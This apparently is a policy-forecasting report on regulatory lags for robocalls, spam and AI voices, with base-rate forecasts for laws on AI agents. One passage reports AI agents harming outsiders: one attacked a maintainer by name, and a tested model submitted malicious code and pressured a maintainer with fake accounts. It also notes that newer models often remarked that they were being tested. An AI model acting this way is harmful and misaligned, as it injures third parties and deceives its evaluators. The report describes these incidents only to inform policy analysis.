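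Reporters had no official estimate of job losses to compare with the industry's, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the FTC and the FCC had not studied how many jobs the registry might eliminate. The Sun Journal reported that the official count of telemarketers was about a ninth of the industry's, that nobody had resolved the difference, and that nobody disputed the claim that a third of telemarketers would lose their jobs. Estimates of the industry's size were also imprecise. In a statement published by the FCC (2003), one commissioner cited industry estimates that outbound telemarketing brought in $300 billion to $600 billion a year.

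Some lobbying forecasts can never be checked because they helped to defeat the rule they described. Realtors claimed that the 2003 fax rule would require 67 million written permissions a year, but Congress replaced the rule before it took effect, so nobody counted the permissions. AT&T's warning about the cost of marking telephone directories also helped to defeat a rule and can't be checked. The forecasts that can be checked come mostly from campaigns that failed, and there is no way to know whether those from successful campaigns were more accurate.

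### Spam, solved by 2006

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." CBS News' *Gates* described three methods he proposed. A sender might have to solve a puzzle that only a human could manage. The sender's computer might have to do a calculation that was trivial for a few messages but too expensive for millions. Or the recipient might set a price for email from strangers and charge it only if the message was unwanted. Gates thought that charging money would win in the long run.

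Spam made up about 60 percent of email at the time, according to Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*. A Microsoft spokesman gave a softer forecast, saying spam would fall to a manageable level and become "almost an afterthought".

Two years after Bill Gates predicted that spam would be solved, it made up 68 percent of email, down from 77 percent in 2004, according to MX Logic, an email security company. CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* reported that charging for email had made no progress and that neither of the two rival systems for checking senders was widely accepted. MX Logic's chief technology officer said the prediction had failed. Maurene Caplan Grey, an independent analyst, disagreed, saying spam had been solved because filters had made it manageable.

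The score depends on which of them is right about the word "solved":

- If it means that filters keep most spam out of sight, the forecast came true roughly on time for customers of good email providers. America Online's members, for example, saw a steep drop in 2004.
- If it means that spammers began sending less and the fall lasted, the best date is March 2011, when Microsoft seized the servers behind the Rustock botnet. The wait was about seven years, and the ratio is 3.6.
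- If it means that spam became a small part of email, it has not happened. Kaspersky found that 44.99 percent of email was spam in 2025, so the ratio is already more than 11.

The middle reading is the fairest for a forecaster interested in abuse. Gates was proposing ways to make spammers stop, and he described identifying senders and charging them, neither of which is a filter. Prince's retrospective, *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow* (2009), also treats payment as a key part of the prediction. Microsoft's 97 percent estimate came out the same year, and Cluley compared it with the forecast in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*.

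### Caller authentication, working by 2019

Telephone companies made a similar promise about robocalls. In the summer of 2016 the FCC's chairman asked the industry for an action plan, and 33 companies formed a group to write one in 60 days. The group published its report that October (Robocall Strike Force, 2016). By then it had persuaded engineers to move approval of the standards for caller authentication, in which carriers vouch for the numbers callers display, from December to October. Final approval of one standard was due five days after the report, but the main standard did not appear until 2018.

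The Strike Force was cautious about results, and its warnings proved correct. It wrote that there was "no silver bullet", that callers would adapt, and that the system needed internet-based networks, which many carriers did not yet have.

The dates came two years later. In November 2018 a new FCC chairman, Ajit Pai, demanded that carriers start using the system by 2019, and 14 of them answered. Their letters appear in ATIS's *Big Voice Providers' Top Executives Highlight Call Authentication Plans Amid Uncertainty*, a news report circulated by an industry standards body:

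| Company | What it promised | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | A large portion, perhaps a substantial majority, of customers' voice minutes signed in 2019 | None reported |
| Comcast | Able to sign calls from all home customers by the end of 2018 | No unexpected difficulties |
| Charter | Begin signing calls in 2019 | Suitable software from other firms |
| CenturyLink | Able to sign calls on its internet-based network by the end of 2019 | None reported |
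| Frontier | Full use for its internet-based calls by November 2019 | None reported |
| AT&T | Sixteen steps over the next year | Delays beyond its control |
| TDS | Tests in 2019 | Would plan after the tests |

Pai had expected carriers to do this voluntarily. Seven weeks before the end of 2019, T-Mobile, Comcast and Inteliquent announced what Pai described as the first end-to-end verification of a call. Pai was generally pleased but warned of a mandate, according to Next TV's *Pai Warns of SHAKEN/STIR Mandate*. Congress ordered one the following month, and the FCC (2020) told Congress that it had required carriers to have the system working on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021.

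Counted from November 2018, the carriers' promised date for being ready was about 1.1 years away and the legal deadline was 2.6 years away, a ratio of 2.3. This ratio uses the legal deadline as a stand-in for the day most carriers were actually ready. The delay is longer for people answering the phone. The three grades in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) add up to 47.5 percent of calls arriving with a signature that month, which was a record but still less than half. If the promise was that most calls would carry a signature, the ratio is at least 7.

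This is harsh on the large carriers, which promised only to equip their own networks. In 2025, 85 percent of the traffic they exchanged with each other was signed, compared with 17.5 percent between smaller carriers, according to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026). The large carriers may have largely kept their promises by then, but the public benefit depended on hundreds of companies that had made none.

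The promises also bound nobody. Until the June 2021 deadline, a carrier that had promised nothing had no legal duty to sign calls.

### Predicting the next rule or the next fine

In his warning, Pai predicted that regulation would arrive, and it did. His prediction was unusual because he ran the agency that would write the rule.

Outsiders made worse predictions. In August 2005 Eric Holmen, vice president of a company that left recorded sales messages on answering machines, predicted that there would eventually be a do-not-spam list. The FTC had rejected such a list a year earlier. Twenty-one years after Holmen's prediction there is still no list, but the prediction can't be scored because he gave no date and could still turn out to be right. A warning that "regulation is coming" to a new technology has the same defect, and a forecaster should give it no weight until someone specifies the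 rule and the year.

Predictions of penalties can also overshoot if they treat the legal maximum as a forecast. In 2005, a company that called a number on the Do Not Call Registry risked a fine of up to $11,000 per call. The FTC had received 900,000 complaints by then, so if each complaint reflected one illegal call, the maximum fines would have totaled $9.9 billion. The agency had fined 12 companies hundreds of thousands of dollars each, or less than $12 million in total. The maximum was therefore more than 800 times the actual fines. Many complaints were probably about lawful calls, but even if nine-tenths were, the maximum would still have been more than 80 times the actual fines. The FTC said it had enough staff to investigate only companies that drew several complaints.

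### Regulators overestimate too

Self-interest does not explain every overshoot. The 1992 estimates that helped defeat a national do-not-call list put its first-year cost at $20 million to $80 million, which also proved too high. Congress approved $18.1 million for the registry in 2003, according to the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991* (2003). The GAO's *Implementation of the National Do-Not-Call Registry* (2005) reports that the FTC spent about $14.6 million in the first year and $14 million in the second, which was the first full year.

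The 1992 estimates therefore overshot by a factor of between 1.4 and 5.5, or by more after adjusting for inflation. The FTC's budget overshot by a factor of about 1.2, even though the agency was months away from opening the registry and could learn from the many states that already ran lists. Asking for too little money is worse for an agency than asking for too much, so one would expect a modest surplus.

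The FCC attributed the drop since 1992 to better computers and to what the states had learned from running their own lists. If that is right, $80 million may have been a fair estimate for a list built in 1992. The mistake was to leave it unchanged for ten years while the price of computing fell sharply. When companies and agencies estimate what a rule will cost, they tend to leave out the savings people find once they have to comply.

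Regulators' predictions can also be accurate. The FTC's forecast of about 60 million registered numbers in the first year scores 0.97, and the agency could draw on sign-ups in dozens of states. Pai had no comparable experience in 2018, and he was as optimistic about caller authentication as the carriers were.

### A correction, and when to leave it out

Each prediction has a kind reading and a harsh one:

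| Prediction | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| American Teleservices Association, share of jobs lost | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Direct Marketing Association, share of jobs lost | 1.4 | 11 |
| Gates, spam solved | 1 | More than 11 |
| Carriers, authentication in use | 2.3 | At least 7 |
| Commenters in 1992, cost of a national list | 1.4 | 5.5 |

The middle of each range is between about 3 and 4, using the geometric mean because these are ratios. Dividing a predicted loss by 3.5, or multiplying a promised time by 3.5, is a workable correction, though any factor from 1 to 10 is possible.

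Suppose a trade group says that a rule making AI agents identify themselves will destroy 35 percent of the 600,000 jobs in its industry, or 210,000 jobs. The forecaster first looks for an official count of the industry's jobs and finds 100,000. Dividing 35 percent by 3.5 gives 10 percent, so the corrected estimate is 10,000 lost jobs. Replacing the job count lowers the estimate more than dividing by 3.5 does, as it did in 2003. If a software company promises that every AI agent will carry a verifiable identity within two years, the forecaster multiplies by 3.5 and gets a corrected estimate of seven years.

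The correction has little evidence behind it. Two of the five predictions concern the same event, none concerns AI, and the 3.5 would change if one more case were added. The selection is also unfair to forecasters, since people remember the predictions that failed. Cluley, for example, expected the Davos speech to haunt Gates for years. Few people remember that the Strike Force warned against expecting a cure, or that the head of Bandwidth, a small carrier, wrote in 2018 that even widespread authentication would not be "an immediate panacea". Both were right, and multiplying their forecasts by 3.5 would have made them less accurate. The correction applies to confident claims from people who benefit from being believed.

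The correction should also be smaller when one company can keep the promise alone. In November 2003 Gates wrote that early reports showed Microsoft's new filter blocking as much as 95 percent of spam. Microsoft could install that filter on its own, and filters were responsible for most of what people later credited as progress. Charging for email needed every provider to take part, and it never happened. Call authentication needs every carrier on a call's route to take part, and it is still less than half finished. A developer's promise about how its own AI agents will behave should therefore get the smaller correction. A promise that other people's agents will be identifiable depends on others, so it should get the full correction or more.

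## How fast have regulators moved on AI voices and AI agents so far?

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there got a call in which a voice like President Joe Biden's told them to stay home and save their votes for the general election. The voice was a clone, synthetic speech that software makes from a recording of a real person. Eighteen days later, the FCC announced that the TCPA's limits on recorded calls already applied to AI-generated voices.

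None of the five older abuses drew a response that fast. But the FCC responded by reinterpreting an old law, and it has not finished the rules on AI calls that it proposed six months later. Similarly, older laws cover much of what AI agents do, and legislators have written very little specifically about agents.

### Eighteen days or one year?

The 18 days between the fake Biden call and the FCC's ruling are not comparable with the older lags, because the abuse began before that call. In March and April 2023, The Washington Post and CNN reported that swindlers were apparently cloning the voices of people's relatives to extract money. The FCC opened an inquiry into AI calls on 16 November 2023, and the commissioners wrote that voice cloning appeared to fall within the TCPA. On 16 January 2024, five days before the New Hampshire calls, 26 state attorneys general urged them to confirm it. The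 ruling came 12 weeks after the inquiry opened and about 11 months after the first prominent press reports, so the lag is about one year if AI voice abuse emerged in 2023.

Congress restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" but never defined the phrase. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking. A federal appeals court had taken a similar view the year before. The FCC also refused to make an exception for software claimed to be as good as a live agent. Callers who use AI voices must therefore follow the same consent and identification rules as those who play recordings.

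The ruling was quick partly because the commissioners did not have to draft a new duty, estimate its cost or give callers time to adapt. It also helped that USTelecom, a trade group for telephone companies, and the attorneys general had asked for the ruling, and no commenter objected. The New Hampshire calls, made in an election year, then gave the commissioners a reason to finish at once. They adopted the ruling unanimously on 2 February, and it took effect on its release on 8 February.

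Since a June 2025 Supreme Court decision, judges can reject the FCC's reading of the TCPA. They are unlikely to do so for cloned voices, which are artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. They are more likely to where the act's old wording fits new technology badly. AI-written text messages, for example, fall under the act only if the sender uses an autodialer, and lawyers have argued for years about which machines count as one.

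The ruling also applied the TCPA's exemptions to AI voices, including the one for noncommercial calls to home landlines, so a campaign can call those lines with an AI voice without getting consent first.

### One fine, probably unpaid

The FCC punished the person behind the New Hampshire calls, but not under its new ruling. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked with Biden's primary challenger Dean Phillips, wrote the script and hired an acquaintance to make the recording. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Kramer also chose the false caller ID number, which belonged to a prominent local political operative, and told another company to send the calls to the carrier, Lingo Telecom. The FCC decided that these actions made Kramer the caller, though someone else had placed the calls.

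The FCC (2024) proposed a $6 million fine on 23 May and made it final on 26 September, eight months after the calls. That was fast for the FCC, which took until 2023 to fine Jacob Wohl and John Burkman just over $5 million for robocalls meant to discourage voters in 2020. But the FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act for displaying a false number to deceive people, so the calls would have been just as illegal if a human impressionist had recorded them.

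The FCC gave Kramer 30 days to pay the $6 million fine before the case went to the Justice Department for collection, according to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*. It is unclear whether Kramer has paid anything, but the government's record makes it unlikely. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) reports that between January 2018 and November 2023 the FCC referred nine robocall cases to the Justice Department, which actively pursued collection in two. Neither agency collected any of the penalties imposed in 2023. In 2024 the department reached a $10 million settlement with a company that had helped place billions of illegal calls, then suspended the payment because the company could not afford it.

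Regulators had an easier time with the carrier, Lingo, which had vouched for the false numbers and agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of state criminal charges in June 2025. One settlement and one doubtful fine do not amount to regular penalties, so enforcement against AI voices cannot yet be counted as effective, three years after they emerged.

### The rules that did not follow

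On 7 August 2024 the commissioners proposed rules written for AI calls. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), which shares its title with the ruling, would have defined an AI-generated call as an outgoing call or text that uses machine learning or similar computing to produce its voice or words. Callers would have had two main duties:

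- When they ask for consent to automated calls, they would have to explain that it may cover AI-generated ones.
- At the start of every call with an AI-generated voice, they would have to disclose that AI is in use.

The proposal would have let people with speech or hearing disabilities use synthetic voices without meeting the TCPA's consent requirement. It did not cover software that answers incoming calls.

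The comment period ended on 25 October 2024. More than two years later, the FCC has not adopted the rules. A House bill that would require robocallers to disclose their use of AI was still pending in May 2026.

Party politics alone doesn't explain the delay well. According to RCR Wireless, Brendan Carr, a Republican, voted for the proposal along with the three Democrats, and the fifth commissioner supported part of it. Carr became chairman in January 2025 and could have completed the rule, but the new leadership focused on other issues. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, Carr (2026) still calls robocalls the FCC's top consumer protection priority, but the April 2026 proposal it accompanies is about how well carriers check their customers. The FCC also loosened other consent rules. It repealed a requirement that people agree to calls from one seller at a time, which a court had struck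 down, and postponed new rules on how people withdraw consent.

The proposal was also harder to finish than the ruling. The commissioners asked how to define an AI call in a way that would stay current, and whether companies would have to ask again for consent from customers who had already agreed to automated calls. Large companies rely on those consents every day, so they had a reason to object that they had not had in January. The ruling may also have made the proposal less urgent, because once AI calls needed consent, the proposal mainly added a disclosure for people who had already agreed to be called.

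The old law does not require anyone to disclose the use of AI, so the FCC could not create that duty by reinterpreting the law. It had to write a new regulation and continue that work through a change of president.

### The petition to allow unsolicited political calls

The next serious attempt to change the rule came from callers who wanted it relaxed. On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns on economic policy, asked the FCC for a waiver that would let all noncommercial political callers call cellphones with recorded or AI-generated voices without prior consent.

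The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the conditions the group offered. Callers could ring the same number no more than three times in 30 days, would have to provide an automated way to opt out and keep a do-not-call list, and could not make calls that cost the recipient money. The same frequency limit already applies to noncommercial recorded calls to landlines.

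The group argued that the rules suppress political speech and that AI would let campaigns reach voters in more languages. It also said the calls would improve polling, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Its best point was that the rules are inconsistent, since the same call is already legal on a landline and the FCC exempts some calls to cellphones about parcels and bank accounts. But people who get calls about parcels have usually ordered one. And because most American adults no longer have a landline, an exemption for cellphones would expose far more people to these calls than the landline exemption does.

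Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, thought the waiver would weaken a major deterrent to deceptive calls, though some laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply.

 

A forger who imitates a candidate breaks the law with or without a waiver. But lawful AI calls would make forged ones harder to notice, because an unsolicited AI call would no longer be a sign that something was wrong.

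The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) came out on 4 September, four days after the request was filed. The same notice covered a petition from Joe Shields, who had waited 15 weeks. Shields wanted the FCC to rule that a system sending thousands of texts an hour is an autodialer even if a person clicks "send" on each one as a formality.

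The waiver petition was still pending on 20 October, the day after comments closed and two weeks before the midterm elections. EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) reports that an FCC spokesperson had told Al Jazeera the agency had no plans to move the petition toward an order. The consent requirement therefore stayed in place, but a waiver needs no vote in Congress, so the FCC could grant a later request and remove the requirement about as quickly as the 2024 ruling confirmed it.

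### When did AI agents emerge?

AI agents emerged in 2026, if emergence means that ordinary customers could buy one that contacts strangers or spends money without asking for approval. Earlier products came close, such as Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025. It could fill in forms and order groceries on websites, but OpenAI designed it to ask for approval before sending an email or placing an order.

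In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through the accounts a user connects. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's competing agent, Muse, spread faster. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Sellers can now rent an agent to email thousands of strangers, and swindlers can rent one to hold a separate conversation with each of them.

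Agents had also begun to act against outsiders. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain widely used charting software, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a post attacking him by name.

The best-documented incident happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the person who maintained it. The institute found no resulting harm. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it describes replaying the scenario. The model attacked just as often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately it often answered that such an attack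 would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Neither incident shows that agents are bothering people on a large scale, because one involved a single agent and the other took place with safeguards removed. They show only that the danger is real. The 2026 start date is therefore based on what customers could buy. Counting from Operator in 2025 instead would add one year to every lag.

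### What binds AI agents in December 2026

Hardly any of the binding rules that reach agents mention them.

| Jurisdiction | Binding rule | In force since | Names agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Consent for calls in an artificial voice | December 1992; FCC confirmed that it covers AI in February 2024 | No |
| United States | Honest headers and a way to refuse marketing email | January 2004 | No |
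| United States | Contracts made by "electronic agents" can be valid | October 2000 | Yes, but it does not restrict them |
| California | No bots that pose as people to sell things or sway votes | July 2019 | Names bots |
| Utah | Companies answer for what their generative AI does | May 2024 | Names generative AI |
| California | No defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously | January 2026 | Names AI that acts autonomously |
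| European Union | Systems must let people know they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | No |
| Britain | Consent for automated sales calls | December 2003 | No |
| China | Labels on synthetic voices that could mislead | January 2023 | No |

### The United States: old law for new callers

American law's requirements for an AI agent depend on what the agent does. Suppose someone tells an agent to find a plumber, and it calls ten of them in a synthetic voice. The TCPA does not require consent for such calls to a business landline, but it does for calls to a cellphone, which many plumbers use. A plumber who advertises a cellphone number has arguably agreed to calls from customers, but perhaps not to synthetic-voice calls made on their behalf.

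If an AI agent emails 300 landlords to ask for a lower rent, the landlords have no right under the spam law to make it stop, because the law covers messages whose main purpose is to advertise or promote something. They would have that right if the agent were selling insurance. Sending unwanted requests in bulk took too much work to be common when Congress wrote the law, because a person had to write each message.

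Purchases are the one area where Congress has written about agents. The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action, which is close to the modern meaning. Congress wanted to make online trade reliable, so the act protects contracts that such programs make, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds. It does not limit what these programs may buy or whom they may approach.

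Attribution is likely to be the hard question for calls too. Kramer was clearly responsible for the New Hampshire calls because he wrote the words and chose the number. A shopkeeper who tells an agent to "find more customers" and learns a week later that it has called 5,000 people has done neither. The FCC's test is whether a person was so involved in placing a call that they effectively initiated it. Judges could find that giving an agent a telephone account and a goal meets that test, but the Kramer case does not settle the question.

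Federal guidance mentions AI agents, but companies don't have to follow it. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for advice on making agents secure, and in February it started a program to develop standards for them.

### The states, and the effort to stop them

States have come closest to rules about agents. California's 2019 law bans using a bot, defined as an online account that runs almost entirely without a person, to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An agent that poses as a human seller on a large website fits that description well. The law took effect seven years before consumer agents arrived, so the lag to a first local rule isn't a useful measure here, as with the robocalls that returned in 2007.

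Newer state laws limit defendants' ability to blame AI. Under Utah's law, a company that breaks consumer law cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system have not been able to argue that it caused the harm autonomously. These laws would help a victim sue the shopkeeper in the example above, but they do not make the 5,000 calls themselves illegal. Since the same date, California has also required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which may help regulators notice problems sooner.

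The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws without first passing a national one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

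An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the states' rules remain in force until a court, Congress or a valid federal regulation overrides them. States have kept legislating, and in 2026 Louisiana, Tennessee and Vermont passed laws requiring disclosure in certain AI-generated campaign messages, according to EconoTimes. The threat of a federal lawsuit may still discourage other legislatures. That would matter more for agents than for the older abuses, because states wrote most of the early rules in those cases. In 2003 Congress overrode stricter state laws on spam, but it passed a national law at the same time.

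On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. Like the FCC, the nonprofits are trying to apply an old law to a new technology, but using a business-conduct statute to stop an industry's research is much more ambitious than applying the word "artificial" to an artificial voice. Even if the nonprofits win, the result would not be a rule about how agents may treat strangers, so the suit does not count toward the national-rule milestone.

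### The European Union

The EU has the broadest binding law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which includes agents without naming them. Its duties arrived in stages:

- Since February 2025 it has banned certain uses, including manipulative techniques that cause people significant harm.
- Since August 2025 developers of general-purpose models, the kind on which agents run, have had to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones have had to assess and reduce serious risks.
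- Since August 2026 providers have had to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A 2026 amendment postponed the strictest duties, those for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, it postponed them to August 2028. It left the duty to disclose in place.

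That duty is the closest thing in the West to a national rule on agents, and it became binding in the year that agents emerged. European legislators were early because they wrote rules for AI in general, beginning with a proposal in April 2021, but the general wording leaves a gap. The duty covers systems intended to interact directly with people. A company could argue that its agent is intended to interact with the user, and that a landlord who gets the agent's email is a bystander. A regulator would probably reject that argument if the company advertised the agent for writing to landlords. The act also gives the landlord no right to refuse further messages. If the email is marketing, the 2002 directive on electronic privacy already requires consent, as it does for automated sales calls.

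### Britain

Britain has not passed a general AI law, so agents fall under rules on marketing, data and consumer protection. Since December 2003 its privacy regulations have required consent for sales calls by automated systems that transmit sounds other than live speech. A synthetic voice probably doesn't count as live speech, but the drafters had recordings in mind, and it is less clear whether the rule covers an agent that listens and answers. In 2025 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for breaking these regulations from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, has also been able to fine companies directly for misleading customers, whether through a person or a program.

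British officials have issued only guidance specific to agents. The data protection regulator published its early views on them in January 2026, and the Competition and Markets Authority advised businesses in March on how consumer law applies when they use agents. The institute that reported the July incident, one of the clearest warnings about agents, is a research body and cannot make rules or impose fines.

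### China

China regulated AI voices before the United States had noticed much abuse of them. Its rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, took effect on 10 January 2023. Providers must label synthetic speech that could mislead the public and must tell users to get the consent of anyone whose voice they clone. Since September 2025, further rules have required labels on AI-generated content in general, including audible labels on audio. These rules apply to an AI agent's voice and text, but not to its decisions about whom to contact or what to buy.

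Chinese officials do mention agents in policy documents, often to encourage them. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70 percent adoption for new smart devices and agents by 2027. A few months later, when an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly, government security bodies warned users about its access to their files and accounts. The warnings put no new duty on the agent's developers.

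## What forecast do the base rates support for AI-agent harms?

By early 2029, at least one US state will probably have a law in force that places duties on people who make or use AI agents. A similar federal rule is more likely than not by 2034. Effective enforcement against sales and fraud by agents will probably not come before 2037. These forecasts are based on the base rates for phone and email abuse, adjusted for how agents differ. Most of the adjustments are judgments, and each is listed below with its size so that readers can remove any they disagree with.

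### Three questions that somebody could settle

"Regulators will act on AI agents" is useless as a forecast, because almost any press release would make it true. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which pools the predictions of many volunteers, shows how to do better. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* counted only a statute that mentioned AI explicitly and created binding requirements. It ruled out executive orders, research funding and laws that merely define AI. The three questions here follow that model:

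1. Is a state statute in force that names AI agents, or describes AI systems that act for a user without approval of each step, and that requires or forbids something when they contact, deceive, buy from or attack other people? An official or a victim must be able to enforce it, and it must have taken effect after 5 December 2026.
2. Is an act of Congress or a federal regulation in force nationwide that meets the same terms? Executive orders, guidance and new readings of old laws do not count.
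3. Have unsolicited sales pitches and scams by AI agents fallen? A published national count must stay at least 20 percent below its peak for two full calendar years. If nobody publishes a count, authorities must collect at least three penalties for this conduct in each of two successive years.

The cutoff date in the first question excludes California's 2019 law on bots. On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). That law comes close but does not qualify, because an agent that pesters strangers would not break it. Illinois legislators considered a bill on the deception of consumers by AI agents, but Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed it as failed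 by June.

The words "in force" matter because a signed law may never take effect. Colorado's governor signed a sweeping AI law in 2024, but legislators kept working to revise it, and the governor signed a replacement in 2026, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Parts of a law can also take effect at different times. California's companion-chatbot law took effect in January 2026, but its reporting duties begin in July 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026).

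### How the adjustments work

The starting figures use the constant yearly rates from the older cases. The four deadlines are the ends of 2027, 2029, 2031 and 2036, about 1, 3, 5 and 10 years away. Each adjustment multiplies the yearly rate, and the probabilities are recalculated from the new rate, so doubling the rate less than doubles the probability.

Adjusting the rate updates the forecasts for all four dates at once and ensures that the probability never falls as the deadline moves later. A forecaster can also adjust the rate for only some years, such as the rest of a president's term.

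### A state law on agents

Excluding live sales calls, which involved no new machine, there were three first state laws in eight years of waiting among the older cases, or 0.375 a year.

| Step | Change to yearly rate | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | 0.375 | 31% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| No older abuse met a state law within a year | × 0.5 in 2027 | 17% | 61% | 82% | 97% |
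| Legislators are already writing AI laws | × 2 | 31% | 85% | 97% | over 99% |
| Broader laws already reach agents | × 0.75 | 25% | 75% | 92% | over 99% |
| Congress or the courts may block state laws | × 0.8 | 20% | 68% | 87% | 99% |
| Forecast, capped at 95% | | 20% | 68% | 87% | 95% |
| Range | | 11–31% | 43–85% | 64–95% | 88–95% |

The low end of the range leaves out the doubling, and the high end leaves out the two reductions that follow it. The cap reflects that three old cases cannot support near-certainty.

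The doubling is based on the number of bills. Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). About 25 states had considered bills on recorded calls two years after the machines went on sale.

Legislators can easily introduce bills, however. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* tracked 210 AI bills in 42 states in 2025, of which 20 became law, or nearly one in ten. We can use this rate to make a second forecast. If legislators introduce five bills on agents in 2027, and each has the same chance, the probability that at least one passes is 39 percent. With ten bills it is 63 percent. The true probabilities are lower because bills copied from one state to another tend to succeed or fail together. Many laws passed in 2027 also would not take effect until 2028. A 20 percent chance that a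 law on agents is in effect by the end of 2027 fits these estimates reasonably well.

Legislators have also focused on other issues, and most of the narrow laws of 2026 concern chatbots and children. Washington, for example, now requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes bills for employers, advertisers, large platforms, healthcare providers and attorneys. A law on agents is still possible in the next session, and the Future of Privacy Forum already lists agents among the emerging topics. A bill that fails one year can also succeed the next. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier version of the No Robo Bosses Act in 2025 and signed the new one a year later.

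The reason for the third reduction, by a fifth, is that members of Congress keep trying to stop states from regulating AI. The House version of the moratorium that senators rejected in 2025 would have barred states from enforcing virtually any AI law, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A larger reduction would be hard to defend because every such attempt has failed so far.

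### A federal rule on agents

Five national rules in 84 years of waiting give a rate of about 0.06 a year.

| Step | Change to yearly rate | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | 0.06 | 6% | 16% | 26% | 45% |
| No older abuse met a national rule in its first five years | × 0.5 to 2031, then 0.085 | 3% | 9% | 14% | 44% |
| AI already has legislators' attention | × 2 | 6% | 16% | 26% | 68% |
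| Agents spread quickly | × 1.5 | 9% | 23% | 36% | 82% |
| Old laws already cover part of the harm | × 0.75 | 6% | 18% | 28% | 72% |
| The White House opposes strong regulation | × 0.5 in 2027 and 2028 | 3% | 13% | 23% | 71% |
| Range | | 1–9% | 4–23% | 9–36% | 33–82% |

Here the low end leaves out the two increases, and the high end leaves out the last two reductions.

From 2032, the first adjustment uses the older cases' rate after their fifth year, about 0.085. For the first five years, the record alone would justify a rate near zero, and halving the rate is a compromise.

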